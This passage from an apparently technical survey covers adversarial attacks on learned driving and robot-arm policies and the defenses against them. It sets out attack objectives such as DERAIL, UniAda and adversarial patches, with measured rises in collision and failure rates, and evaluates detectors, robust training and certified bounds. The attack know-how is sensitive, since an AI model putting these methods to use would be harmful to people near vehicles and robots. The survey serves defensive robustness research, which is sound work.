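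The attack on the lane detector is only indirect evidence about behavior cloning. The detector learns from labeled lane lines, and hand-written software then decides how to steer. The attack caused errors in lane detection, whereas an attack on a cloned policy changes an action learned from a driver.

Openpilot is a mixed case, however, because its network predicted a path for the car directly as well as the lane lines, according to *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (Jiao, Liang and colleagues, 2021). The planner averaged this path with the two lane lines, weighting each by the network's confidence in it. For example, if confidence in each lane line falls from 0.9 to 0.3 while confidence in the predicted path stays at 0.6, the path's share of the average rises from 25 to 50 percent.

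As the car approached a dirty road patch, openpilot's confidence in the lane lines fell and it gave more weight to its predicted path, but that path also bent away from the lane. If openpilot's developers trained its path prediction on the paths people drove, the patch also misled something close to a cloned action. Jiao and colleagues reduced the sideways deviation by 55 to 90 percent with a planner that estimated the uncertainty of the lane lines and steered more cautiously when that uncertainty was high.

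Errors in lane detection poorly predict where the car will go. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen (2021) compared four types of lane detector under three attacks. The detector that was most robust on the usual accuracy measures was the least robust when a simulated car followed its output. One reason is that a car can stay in its lane when the detected lines are shifted but still parallel to the real ones, while a smaller error in their angle can steer it out of the lane.

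### Steering and speed together

More recent driving policies also control speed, which gives an attacker a second output to change. *UniAda*, by Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, computes one faint pattern for a whole video that shifts steering and acceleration together. They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who studied action chunks. For output $i$ of a driving model $m$, and a desired direction $d_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, the loss on a frame $x$ is

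$$L_i(x,\delta) = \frac{1}{\beta}\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d_i\,\big(m_i(x+\delta)-m_i(x)\big)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\beta$ controls how sharply the loss falls as the output moves in the desired direction. The attack minimizes the weighted sum of the steering and acceleration losses over all frames. Frames on which the pattern works badly have larger losses and steeper gradients, so the search gives them more attention.

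UniAda measures the progress of each output during the search and gives more weight to the one that is behind, because one output may be much easier to shift than another. In one example, acceleration changed quickly at first while steering barely moved, and a search with fixed weights could have continued to favor acceleration.

The researchers tested two imitation models, CILRS and CILR, on simulated drives, and a model called MotionTransformer on real ones. They limited the perturbations to 2 brightness steps out of 255 for simulated images and 5 for real images. The table gives the average shift to the right and the average increase in speed.

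| Model | Steering, adaptive weights | Steering, equal weights | Speed, adaptive weights | Speed, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | 29.2° | 22.2° | 22.3 km/h | 21.9 km/h |
| CILR | 25.6° | 22.6° | 19.6 km/h | 17.4 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | 3.5° | 3.1° | 11.0 km/h | 1.1 km/h |

In one simulated scene where the car should have stopped for a pedestrian, the pattern shifted CILRS's steering by 39.9 degrees and its speed by 22.9 kilometers per hour. A pattern of 2 steps out of 255 would almost certainly not hide the pedestrian from a person, so no demonstrator would act this way.

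MotionTransformer's steering was much harder to change, even with the larger budget. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the model also uses optical flow, a record of how points move between frames, which their attack did not alter. An attacker who changed the camera stream before the car computed the flow might affect both inputs.

The videos had only 15 to 66 frames, and the researchers tested each pattern on the same video used to compute it. The results show that one pattern can work throughout a short scene, but they don't show that it would work on another street. As in the billboard tests, the wrong outputs had no effect on the next frame.

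### Planners that choose among candidate paths

Many current driving models predict a path for the next few seconds instead of a single steering angle. Some use a neural network to score a fixed set of candidate paths based on the camera images, then choose the highest-scoring one. If a safe path scores 2.1 and a dangerous one 2.0, an attacker only needs to shift the difference by slightly more than 0.1 to make the car choose the dangerous path.

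The DERAIL attack exploits this. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) tested it on four planners. One, DiffusionDrive, refines a small set of candidates by diffusion. The other three are versions of GTRS that choose from 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 ready-made paths, respectively. The smallest scores paths only by imitation, while the two larger ones, GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense, also predict collisions, departures from the road and other problems.

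Choosing the highest score gives no useful gradient, for the same reason as in an energy-based policy. During the search, the attack therefore replaces the choice with a weighted average of all the candidates:

$$\hat\tau = \sum_{v} \frac{e^{\beta \ell_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{\beta \ell_u}}\;\tau^{(v)}$$

Here $\tau^{(v)}$ is candidate path $v$, $\ell_v$ is its score, and a larger $\beta$ brings the average closer to the top-scoring path. The attack then pushes this average toward three kinds of dangerous driving:

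- **Forward aggression** rewards distance traveled ahead and penalizes sideways corrections, so the car doesn't steer around obstacles.
- **Boundary push** rewards sideways movement, to take the car off the road or into the wrong lane.
- **Sudden braking** rewards slow progress and abrupt changes in speed.

None of these attacks needs the human driver's recorded path. DERAIL changes the front camera image by up to 8/255 and recomputes the change for every frame. On DiffusionDrive, it raised the collision rate from 1.0 percent to 38.4 percent. The older diffusion-policy attack by Chen and colleagues, which targets noise prediction, raised it to 21.0 percent, while distorting the image features left it at 1.0 percent.

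Both attacks used the same number of updates and the same budget, so the difference comes from their objectives. Bouzidi and colleagues checked this by computing the gradient of a separate loss that measured collisions directly. On two recorded drives, DERAIL's gradients had average cosine similarities of 0.35 and 0.50 with this collision gradient, while those of the older noise-prediction attack were close to zero. The older attack made the planner worse at denoising but did not specifically push it toward a crash.

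Predicting collisions didn't reliably protect the larger versions of GTRS, because the predictions came from the same perturbed images. The planners had no separate check that compared the chosen path with the positions of other vehicles. GTRS-Dense was the most resistant of the four, but it still collided in about a quarter of the scenarios.

The researchers also tried a patch on the back of another vehicle, covering half of the vehicle's area in the image. The same patch had to work in every scene. The table gives collision rates with and without each attack.

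| Planner | Digital noise | Patch on a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.0% → 38.4% | 1.3% → 13.6% |
| GTRS, smallest version | 11.3% → 50.7% | 9.3% → 10.7% |
| GTRS-Aug | 9.5% → 45.0% | 2.6% → 9.1% |
| GTRS-Dense | 7.9% → 25.8% | 0.7% → 2.9% |

The patches did much less damage than the noise, and they had almost no effect on the smallest version of GTRS. A patch with random content raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate to only 2.2 percent and left the other planners' rates almost unchanged, so most of the effect on the more vulnerable planners came from optimizing the patch. Comparing the patches with the noise doesn't isolate the effect of limiting the attack to a physical object, because the noise could change with every frame while the patch stayed the same. The researchers also pasted the patch into the images digitally, so the results don't include the effects of printing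 and lighting.

Because the planner chooses from ready-made paths, an attacked car is likely to make an ordinary maneuver in the wrong situation, such as driving at full speed toward a stationary car.

### Attacks through a shared type of network

Driving models with very different outputs often contain a transformer, the type of network that underlies language models. *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2026) targets this shared component in both VLA models and modular driving systems.

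Instead of adding noise to pixels, they rebuild the camera image with an image generator. An encoder compresses the image, and the generator works backward to a starting point $z$ from which it could have produced that image. The attack changes both the starting point and the velocity $u$ that leads back to an image:

$$z_{\text{adv}} = z + \delta_z - \Delta t\,(u + \delta_u)$$

A decoder turns $z_{\text{adv}}$ into the attacked image. The search adjusts $\delta_z$ and $\delta_u$ to change the transformer's features as much as possible, with extra weight on the road and on areas that receive a lot of attention. The generator produces each image in one step, but the search repeats this step many times.

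Zeng and colleagues report that the attack substantially worsened driving on recorded data and in CARLA, and that the images also worked against models not used to create them. They call the attack grey-box, but computing the images requires a transformer's gradients, and therefore its weights. An attacker who knows only that the target contains a transformer would have to compute the images on another model and transfer them.

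The limits apply to the compressed image and the velocity, so they don't cap the change to any one pixel. Whether a person would still see the same scene depends on the finished image. The encoder and decoder can also alter an image slightly even without an attack, so a fair control would be an unperturbed image that has passed through both.

### Whole drives under attack, and a detector

Tests on recorded frames don't show whether a driving model recovers from its errors or compounds them. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) attacked two models, Transfuser and Interfuser, while they drove a 1.13-kilometer route through dense traffic in the CARLA simulator. The attacks changed only the camera images, and other sensors, such as the laser scanner, kept working.

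The researchers used three attacks that need no access to the driving model. Two imitate the stabilizer blur and the electromagnetic color strips from the earlier tests on robot arms. The third adds faint patterns, limited to 4 or 8 brightness steps, that make object detectors detect objects that aren't there. They simulated all three attacks and applied some only every 4 or 11 time steps.

The driving score fell by up to 99 percent, and occasional interference was enough to cause severe failures. Although one bad frame can shift an openpilot car by only 0.3 millimeters, repeated interference adds up. A limit on steering speed also doesn't prevent a car from braking for a nonexistent obstacle or hitting a real one.

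The score needs careful reading. It multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes half the route and does both once scores

$$50 \times 0.5 \times 0.7 = 17.5$$

A car that stops safely after 10 meters and never moves again has completed less than 1 percent of the route, so it also loses 99 percent of a perfect score. A person who lost the view might stop too, so the score alone cannot show whether the car drove in a way a person would not. Determining that requires records of collisions and of the car's distance from the center of its lane. The results also come from a single route.

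Sahu and colleagues also built a detector, AD², that runs alongside the driving model and needs only the camera images. It checks that the left, center and right cameras show the same things where their views overlap, and that the scene changes very little in the 0.05 seconds between consecutive frames.

The detector compresses each of the three images into 64 numbers. One small transformer compares the camera views with each other, and another compares the current frame with the previous one. A final stage labels the input as normal or as one of the three attacks. In CARLA tests, AD² detected attacks better than existing methods with less computation. When it finds an attack, the car could raise an alarm or come to a safe stop.

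The detector was trained on the same three attacks used to test it, which makes the test easier than detecting attacks on the road. An attacker who knew about the detector could also look for a perturbation that misleads the driving model while keeping the cameras and frames consistent. Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks on detectors are possible, but suggest that they may take too much computation to use against a car in real time. That argument doesn't apply to a printed object, because the attacker can do all the computation in advance.

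### Evidence from production cars

*Dirty Road Can Attack* describes the best-known tests on a commercial car, in which researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent put white stickers on a stretch of road without lane lines, and Tesla's Autopilot followed them as if they marked a lane. Sato and Chen add that the stickers led a Tesla Model S into the adjacent lane, and that another group misled the same model at night by projecting false lines from a drone.

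Unlike most driving attacks, these tests involved a real car responding to a real change on the road. But they provide little evidence about cloned behavior, because reverse engineering showed that the Model S used a network that classified each pixel as part of a lane line or not, a labeling task like openpilot's lane detection. A human driver on an unmarked road might also follow a neat row of white stickers.

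The stickers may also be much less effective on ordinary roads. In the openpilot tests, which included real lane lines, the best white line succeeded in only 2.5 percent of scenarios when the attacker could use 12 meters of road. The Tencent stickers covered less than 5 meters.

Cloned driving models are moving closer to commercial use. Bouzidi and colleagues cite Waymo's MotionDiffuser and Nvidia's Cosmos as generative models in commercial-grade systems, although the four planners they attacked were research models. None of the driving attacks described here targeted a production car known to steer mainly by imitating people. The openpilot and Tesla tests attacked lane detection in production systems, while the tests on clearly cloned policies used simulators or recorded images.

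Testing a production car safely is difficult. The dirty road patch team had no access to a private test track, and openpilot would not engage in their car below 28 miles per hour. A convincing test would need a closed track, a car that steers by a cloned policy, a printed object on or beside the road, and, as a control, an ordinary object of the same size.

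## Training and filtering against attacks, and how such defenses are tested

An obvious response to these attacks is to include them in training. Adversarial training replaces each recorded observation with the most harmful version an attacker could make of it, and trains the policy to output the demonstrator's action anyway:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\delta_i \in S} L\big(\pi_\theta(o_i+\delta_i),\, a_i\big)$$

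In adversarial training, the inner maximization is an ordinary attack with the weights held fixed, and the outer minimization is behavior cloning. Each batch of images goes through a few attack steps, and then the weights are updated once on the perturbed images. With ten attack steps per update, training needs about 11 times as many gradient computations as ordinary behavior cloning. The policy learns to resist the perturbations that the attack finds but may remain vulnerable to others.

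### Training the whole policy

Guo and colleagues developed a defense of this kind, also called RobustVLA, alongside their tests of 17 disturbances. Their main version trains π0 with the flow-matching loss:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\omega}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(A^\tau, \omega(o)) - u\big\|^2$$

Here $\omega$ is a disturbance such as blur or a reworded instruction, $A^\tau$ is a partly formed action, and $u$ is the velocity that leads to the demonstrated action. The target $u$ does not depend on $\omega$.

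Training uses one type of disturbance at a time and picks the type with the highest score:

$$r_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_i}}$$

The first term measures how much type $i$ has raised the loss. In the second term, $n$ is the number of training steps so far, $n_i$ is the number that used type $i$, and $\alpha$ sets the term's weight. After 1,000 steps with $\alpha = 1$, the second term adds 0.83 for a type used 10 times and 0.12 for one used 500 times. Training therefore concentrates on the most harmful disturbances but still returns to rarely used ones. Projected gradient descent adds a change of up to 8/255 per pixel, and a separate loss trains the policy to handle errors in its own actions.

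Average success under the 17 disturbances rose from 62.6 to 76.6 percent, while success without disturbances barely changed, from 96.0 to 95.5 percent. Success rose from 20.8 to 93.8 percent with dead pixels in the image, but only from 37.1 to 40.8 percent with an external force on the arm. Training on randomly chosen input disturbances, a common alternative, gave an average success of 61.8 percent, no better than the undefended policy.

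Guo and colleagues also tested whether more demonstrations would improve robustness as much. On one real-robot task, increasing the demonstrations from 25 to 100 raised π0's success rate under disturbances from 37.5 to 65 percent, while RobustVLA reached 92.5 percent with 25. The main tests used preset disturbances, so they are much better evidence of robustness to noise and faults than to an attacker who adapts to the defense.

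### Training only the image encoder

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned only OpenVLA's image encoder, using patches from their own EDPA attack. If $E$ is the encoder in training, $E_0$ a frozen copy of the original, and $o \oplus p$ the image with a patch, they minimized

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|E(o)-E_0(o)\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|E(o\oplus p)-E_0(o)\|^2$$

The first term keeps the features of clean images compatible with the rest of the policy. The second pulls the features of a patched image toward those of the clean one. The encoder trains on every intermediate version of the patch, and the attack restarts from random noise every 1,000 steps to keep the patches varied. This method needs no demonstrated actions, so it doesn't depend on how the policy produces its actions.

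Training the encoder against attacks reduced average failure under EDPA patches from 100 to 65.8 percent across the four groups of simulated tasks used in most VLA attack studies (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long). On the Long tasks, however, failure was still 91.2 percent. The training also gave some protection against attacks it hadn't included. Failure under the 2024 patch that pushes actions toward their limits fell from 97.4 to 78.3 percent.

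### When the demonstrated action is the wrong label

Both defenses assume that the right action stays the same when the observation is perturbed. Guo and colleagues argue that the best action should not change because the robot's physical state and task are the same. But training on $(o+\delta, a)$ correctly imitates a demonstrator only if that person would still choose $a$ after seeing the altered image $o+\delta$.

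The assumption that the demonstrated action stays correct after the image is perturbed is safe for faint noise on a picture of a road, but it fails if a patch covers the cup that the robot should grasp. A person watching the camera feed might wait or look for the cup, but the policy is still trained to reach confidently for an object it cannot see. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their patches sometimes cover important objects and that this could harm the encoder.

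Color changes can cause the same problem. Suppose the instruction is to pick up the red ball, and a training disturbance swaps that ball's color with a blue one's. The recorded action is still to pick up the original ball, which now looks blue, so the policy learns to ignore the color word in the instruction.

Labels may also become less accurate as training succeeds. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations computed from adversarially trained classifiers often changed what people saw. If cloned policies behave similarly, people will see a different scene in some of the worst-case images late in training, and the recorded action will no longer match what they would do.

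### What recomputing the attack does to a defense

*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on adversarial fine-tuning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (not the Zhang groups cited above) applied Xu and colleagues' fine-tuning to OpenVLA-OFT, which uses a main camera and a wrist camera, and put a separate EDPA patch in each view. The table gives success rates from 500 simulated attempts per condition.

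| Policy and tasks | No attack | Main camera | Wrist camera | Both, fixed patches | Both, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, Goal | 97.2% | 88.8% | 61.4% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Fine-tuned, Goal | 96.4% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Undefended, Long | 93.2% | 68.4% | 48.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Fine-tuned, Long | 92.6% | 86.8% | 90.8% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

The researchers computed the fixed patches against the undefended policy, so the fixed-patch result for the fine-tuned policy shows only that patches made for the old weights no longer work well on the new ones. An attacker who obtains the new weights can compute new patches. When Zhang and colleagues did so, with the same objective and 50,000 steps, the policy's success rate on the Long tasks fell from 85.2 to 43.8 percent. That removed 41 of the 75 percentage points the defense had seemed to gain, and the remaining 34 are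 a real improvement against this attack.

The defense was much more robust on the Goal tasks, where recomputing the patches lowered performance by only 11 points. Long tasks give small errors more time to build up, which may explain the difference.

Attacking only one camera at a time would have made even the undefended policy look fairly robust, because the other camera still gave it a clean view. On the Long tasks, the two patches together reduced the success rate to 10 percent, whereas it would have been about 35 percent if each patch had reduced success by the same proportion as it did alone.

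Changing the attack's objective did more damage than recomputing the same attack. Fine-tuning had taught the encoder to resist EDPA patches but not patches in general. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the older OpenVLA, which has one camera, using a patch called AGSD that draws the policy's attention to itself. After EDPA fine-tuning, OpenVLA succeeded on 60.4 percent of the Goal tasks under EDPA patches but on only 2.8 percent under AGSD patches. On the Long tasks, the figures were 27.6 and 1.0 percent.

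The 60.4 percent is uncertain, because Xu and colleagues themselves report 26.1 percent for the same model, tasks and type of attack. The cause of the gap is unclear, but with either figure, the defense loses nearly all its effect under AGSD.

### Moving a defense from one task to another

Adversarial fine-tuning is expensive to repeat for every new task, so Zhang and colleagues tested whether a policy could borrow a defense. They subtracted an encoder's original weights from its fine-tuned weights and called the difference a defense update:

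$$\Delta_i = \theta_i^{\text{robust}} - \theta_i$$

Adding the update from the Spatial tasks to the encoder of a policy trained for the Long tasks raised its success under the fixed two-camera attack from 10.0 to 68.6 percent, without any adversarial training on the Long tasks.

Averaging the updates from the Spatial and Object tasks gave a worse result, 62.0 percent. The two updates pointed in almost unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.094, so much of each canceled out. Their average length was 10.6. The average of two vectors with that length and similarity has a length of

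$$10.6 \times \sqrt{\frac{1+0.094}{2}} \approx 7.84$$

Zhang and colleagues kept the direction of the average but restored its length to 10.6, which raised success under attack to 79.4 percent. Stretching it to twice the average reduced success under attack to 54.4 percent and success without an attack from 92.4 to 76.8 percent.

Against recomputed patches, the policy with the stretched update succeeded on 46.6 percent of the Long tasks, about the same as the 43.8 percent from fine-tuning directly on those tasks. The transferred defense also had the same weakness to AGSD. Under that attack, OpenVLA with updates from EDPA fine-tuning succeeded on 2.0 percent of the Goal tasks.

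The method requires encoders with the same architecture and starting weights. Lu and colleagues had earlier found that fine-tuned models inherit much of the weakness of the public model they came from. The newer study suggests that the same repair can also work on related models.

#### Trials on a real arm

Zhang and colleagues tested both defenses on a PiPER tabletop arm controlled by π0 with two cameras. They ran 100 trials for each task and condition, varying object positions and camera viewpoints. The table gives success rates.

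| Task | Undefended, no patch | Undefended, printed patch | Fine-tuned, printed patch | Transferred update, printed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82% | 29% | 59% | 55% |
| Open drawer | 70% | 22% | 50% | 47% |
| Stack cube | 64% | 18% | 43% | 41% |
| Long task | 56% | 12% | 42% | 40% |
| Average | 68.0% | 20.3% | 48.5% | 45.8% |

Fine-tuning recovered about three-fifths of the success lost to the patch, but the arm still failed more than half the time. With 400 trials per average, chance cannot explain the gain, though it could explain the small difference between the two defenses. The trials appear to have used fixed patches, so recomputed patches might do more damage, as they did in simulation. The trials also lacked a random patch for comparison.

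### Keeping attention on the task

*Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by much of the same group, introduced AGSD and a defense against it. VLA models produce actions from a few internal tokens that draw information from the image through attention. AGSD shifts these tokens' attention from the gripper and the object to the patch. It also distorts the image features and their match with the instruction.

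The defense, SARF, uses two copies of the model. A frozen teacher sees the clean image, while a student sees the disturbed one, and training changes only the student's image encoder. The loss has three parts:

$$L = 0.5\,L_{\text{feat}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{attn}} + 0.3\,L_{\text{geo}}$$

The loss $L_{\text{feat}}$ penalizes differences in direction between the student's and teacher's image features. $L_{\text{attn}}$ penalizes differences in the action tokens' attention between the two models. $L_{\text{geo}}$ compares how similar each pair of image tiles is in the two models, with extra weight on tiles relevant to the instruction.

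Training with an attention loss and a feature loss cut OpenVLA's average failure rate under AGSD from 100 to 28.6 percent, compared with 96.6 percent after EDPA fine-tuning. Failure without an attack hardly changed, from 23.2 to 23.5 percent. The attention loss provided most of the protection. On the Spatial tasks, removing it raised failure under AGSD from 17.0 to 87.5 percent, while removing the feature loss raised failure without an attack from 14.4 to 31.6 percent.

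Zhang and colleagues recomputed the AGSD patches against the defended model, which makes their results much stronger evidence than a test with fixed patches. But they kept the same objective, which works partly by capturing attention, and attention is what SARF protects. An attacker who knew about SARF could look for a patch that changes the action without capturing attention. The 17.0 percent failure rate is also suspiciously close to the 15.0 percent for a random patch. Either SARF removed almost all of the weakness on these tasks, or the search failed to find stronger patches.

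On a PiPER arm, a printed AGSD patch cut the average success rate from 72 to 23 percent, and SARF raised it to 65 percent. *VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) extends SARF with a loss on how attention moves from one step to the next, and reports a similar gain across five tasks, from 23.0 to 67.4 percent. In both studies, the researchers who built the defense also designed the attacks used to test it, and Zhang and colleagues list adaptive attacks by third parties as future work.

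### Filtering the image

A filter tries to remove or detect the perturbation before the policy acts on it. JPEG compression and blurring, which are among the simplest filters, did not suppress the patches that Wang and colleagues computed from the first 30 frames of a task. More elaborate filters can be too slow. BYOVLA, an earlier method, finds the image regions that most affect a policy and repaints them with the help of other large models. Guo and colleagues found it 50.6 times slower than RobustVLA. RobustVLA needs about 11 seconds of computation per attempt, so BYOVLA would need about nine minutes. BYOVLA raised average success under their disturbances by only 1.4 points.

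#### Checking the image against the joints

A robot also has a source of information that a patch cannot change, its joint sensors. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use these sensors to check whether the policy sees the arm where it really is. The check has four steps:

1. Use the joint readings, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration to calculate which image tiles should contain the wrist and gripper.
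2. Compare each tile's features with typical features of the robot and of the background, learned from clean images. This gives each tile a weight $w_k$ for how much it resembles the robot, and the weights add up to 1.
3. Measure each tile's distance $d_k$ from the nearest tile where the robot should be, and combine the results:

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k w_k\, d_k^2}$$

4. If $D$ exceeds a threshold, find the tiles that contribute most to it and stop the encoder from attending to them, a few at a time, until $D$ falls below the threshold or the method reaches its limit on hidden tiles.

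If all the weight falls on the real arm, $D$ is zero. If a patch ten tiles away takes 40 percent of it, $D$ is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 100} \approx 6.3$ tiles. The method needs no adversarial examples. The researchers set the threshold using clean images with patches of random noise.

The check flagged 97.8 percent of attacked frames for OpenVLA and 93.8 percent for π0, with false alarms on 1.7 and 0.9 percent of clean frames. If every alarm stopped the robot, a 1.7 percent false alarm rate would stop 97 percent of normal 200-frame attempts, assuming independent errors. In this defense, a false alarm only hides a few tiles, and OpenVLA's average success without an attack stayed at 68 percent. Under the patch that maximizes action errors, the defense raised success from zero to 64 percent.

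The joint check's advantage over image-only detectors was largest when the attacker added a natural-looking picture of a second robot arm. For OpenVLA, most image-only detectors did little better than guessing on this attack. The joint check still separated attacked frames from clean ones almost perfectly. AD², the detector for driving models, also checks for contradictions, but only among camera images, all of which an attacker might alter.

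On a real WidowX arm, OpenVLA put a toy duck in a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with one. With the defense on, it succeeded in 16 of 20.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the check by adding $D$ to the attack's objective, so the patch had to cause wrong actions while keeping $D$ low. When $D$ had a small weight, the patch still worked but the check caught it. A large weight let the patch evade the check, but it then did little more damage than random noise. Penalizing changes to the robot's own features weakened the attack in the same way. This supports Fu and colleagues' idea that these models depend on seeing their own arm, although a similar penalty on background tiles would have been a useful comparison. Both tests used one type of attack on the Spatial tasks.

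The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss a patch that affects the policy's perception of an object but not of the arm. It also needs accurate joint readings and camera calibration. An attacker who falsified the joint readings could make the check hide the wrong part of the image, and a camera knocked a few degrees out of position could trigger the check without any attack.

### Side effects of robust training

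Robust training sometimes lowers performance when there is no attack. Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning the encoder raised OpenVLA's failure rate on the Object tasks from 12.0 to 17.3 percent. In Zhang and colleagues' cross-task study, a transferred update lowered π0's unattacked success on the Long tasks from 81.0 to 75.8 percent. For a robot that is rarely attacked, about five extra failures per hundred attempts could outweigh the benefit.

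A policy with several cameras may also come to depend on just one of them. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Waseda, Kurita and Echizen of "view collapse" in multi-camera VLA models under adversarial training. If training attacks mostly affect one camera, the policy can easily reduce its loss by ignoring that camera. Ordinary tests can miss this dependence because the remaining camera keeps the success rate up. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) reports a case without an attack, in which the main camera's viewpoint changed and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 56.4 percent of the time with a wrist camera but 10.4 percent without one. Blanking each camera in turn would show how much a defended policy relies on it.

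The best-documented side effect is losing the ability to distinguish colors. Watanabe and colleagues trained SmolVLA on images with randomly changed colors, including complete changes of hue, to protect it from their spotlight attack. In simulation, success on the Spatial tasks was 79.4 percent in normal light and 78.8 percent under the optimized spotlight, which had reduced the undefended model's success to zero.

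On grayscale images, the undefended model failed every time, while the defended one succeeded in 80.1 percent of attempts, so the defended model had stopped using color. The ordinary tests had missed this because the simulated tasks rarely require color to tell objects apart.

In a test on a real arm, the robot had to choose between a red and a blue ball of the same shape. Even in normal light, the defended model succeeded in 48.8 percent of trials, compared with 78.8 percent for the undefended one. About 90 percent of the defended model's failures came from picking up the wrong ball. The defense had therefore caused the policy to make errors that a human demonstrator told which ball to take would not make.

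Watanabe and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping hue constant in training and varying only saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness. SmolVLA then succeeded in 95.0 percent of trials in normal light and 88.8 percent under the spotlight. With the same training, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3 percent of trials in normal light, little better than choosing a ball at random, but it had reached only 47.5 percent without the defense.

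### What a convincing test must include

Tests of a defense must use an attacker who knows the defense. The attacker should recompute the perturbation against the final weights and through any filter, with at least as much computation as the original attack used. The attacker should also try different objectives, including ones the defense did not train on, and attack every camera at once. The result to report is the policy's lowest success rate under any of these attacks, which for OpenVLA with EDPA fine-tuning on the Goal tasks is 2.8 percent rather than 60.4 percent.

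A weak search for attacks can make a poor defense look good, so the search should be checked too. The policy's success rate should fall as the patch grows, and a patch that covers the whole image should make almost any task fail. If patches made for another policy do more damage than patches recomputed for the policy being tested, the search has missed stronger patches, as apparently happened with Patil and colleagues' energy-based policy. Even a search that passes these checks can miss a successful attack, and only certified methods can guarantee that none exists within the limits they cover.

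A fair comparison should also test the defended and undefended policies on the same robot in three conditions: without a patch, with a random patch and with an optimized one. The PiPER trials of EDPA fine-tuning, SARF and VLAGuard report unattacked success only for the undefended policy, so they can't show whether the defenses reduce success in normal use. The tasks should require any information that the defense might teach the policy to ignore, such as color or the view from a particular camera.

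People should look at a sample of the perturbed images to confirm that the recorded action is still what a demonstrator would do. Researchers should also record the robot's actions, because the success rate is the same whether a defended arm stops when it can't see the cup or swings across the table.

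## Defenses with mathematical guarantees

Certified defenses come with a proof, called a certificate, that no perturbation within a given budget can change the policy's action, or the outcome of the task, by more than a given amount. For an action, with a budget $S$ and a tolerance $\eta$, the certificate states that

$$\|\pi(o+\delta)-\pi(o)\| \le \eta \quad \text{for every } \delta \in S$$

This formula covers a single observation. A certificate for a whole rollout has to bound the damage when the attacker can perturb every observation and each wrong action changes the observations that follow. Neither kind of certificate guarantees that the policy's original action was correct. For example, a robot that ignores its camera and never moves satisfies the formula with $\eta = 0$.

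### Limiting how quickly the action can change

A policy's Lipschitz constant is the most its action can change per unit of change in the observation. In *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) limit this constant when training cloned policies.

Their bound follows the difference between two inputs through the network. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum, adds a fixed bias and applies an activation function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If no input value differs by more than $d$, the biases cancel and the unit's sum differs by at most $d$ times the total size of its weights. Write $\|W\|_\infty$ for the largest such total in the layer. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so for $M$ layers

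$$\|\pi(x)-\pi(y)\|_\infty \;\le\; \|W_1\|_\infty \|W_2\|_\infty \cdots \|W_M\|_\infty \;\|x-y\|_\infty$$

The linear steering policy described earlier has one layer with 10,000 weights of size 0.001, so its constant is 10. A shift of 4/255 per pixel can turn the wheel by at most 0.157 radians, the same amount the attack achieved. With several layers the bound is usually loose, because each layer rarely produces the worst input for the next.

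Wu and colleagues rescale each layer's weights so that $\|W_i\|_\infty$ equals a trainable positive number $c_i$, and add a penalty to the cloning loss:

$$0.001 \times \max\Big(\prod_i c_i - L,\; 0\Big)$$

The penalty pushes the network toward the target $L$ but doesn't guarantee that the network meets it. The valid bound is therefore the product of the $c_i$ after training, which is easy to compute.

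The experiments used low-dimensional readings such as joint angles and speeds, not images. The tasks were CartPole, in which a cart balances a pole, and three locomotion tasks with simulated bodies that walk or hop. The networks had two hidden layers of 512 units for the locomotion tasks and one of 64 units for CartPole. The demonstrations, 100 rollouts per task, came from policies trained by reinforcement learning rather than from people. The table gives average rewards without noise and under the most damaging of the attacks tested. The last column is the target constant multiplied by the attack's budget, 0.03 per reading.

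| Task | Ordinary cloning, no noise | Bounded, no noise | Ordinary cloning, attacked | Bounded, attacked | Largest change per action component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3340 | 3330 | 889 | 1094 | 1.5 |
| Walker2D | 4378 | 4370 | 1394 | 2268 | 0.9 |
| Humanoid | 5399 | 5313 | 2348 | 3548 | 0.15 |

Without noise, the bounded policies earned almost as much reward as ordinary cloning. They did better than ordinary cloning under attack, but still lost between a third and two-thirds of their reward. A competing method, which trains the policy to act similarly on clean and adversarially perturbed readings, did about as badly under attack as ordinary cloning.

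The guarantees are much weaker than the test results. Hopper's controls run from -1 to 1, so a limit of 1.5 excludes very little. On CartPole, where the policy chooses between two actions, Wu and colleagues' formula limits the change in the action probabilities to 2, although a probability cannot change by more than 1.

#### Why images are harder

An 84-by-84 color image contains 21,168 values. If an attacker shifts each by 16/256, the Euclidean size of the perturbation is

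$$\sqrt{21{,}168} \times \tfrac{16}{256} \approx 9.1$$

A policy with a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 in this measure may still change its action by about 0.9, on a scale from -1 to 1. Keeping the change below 0.05 would require a constant of about 0.0055.

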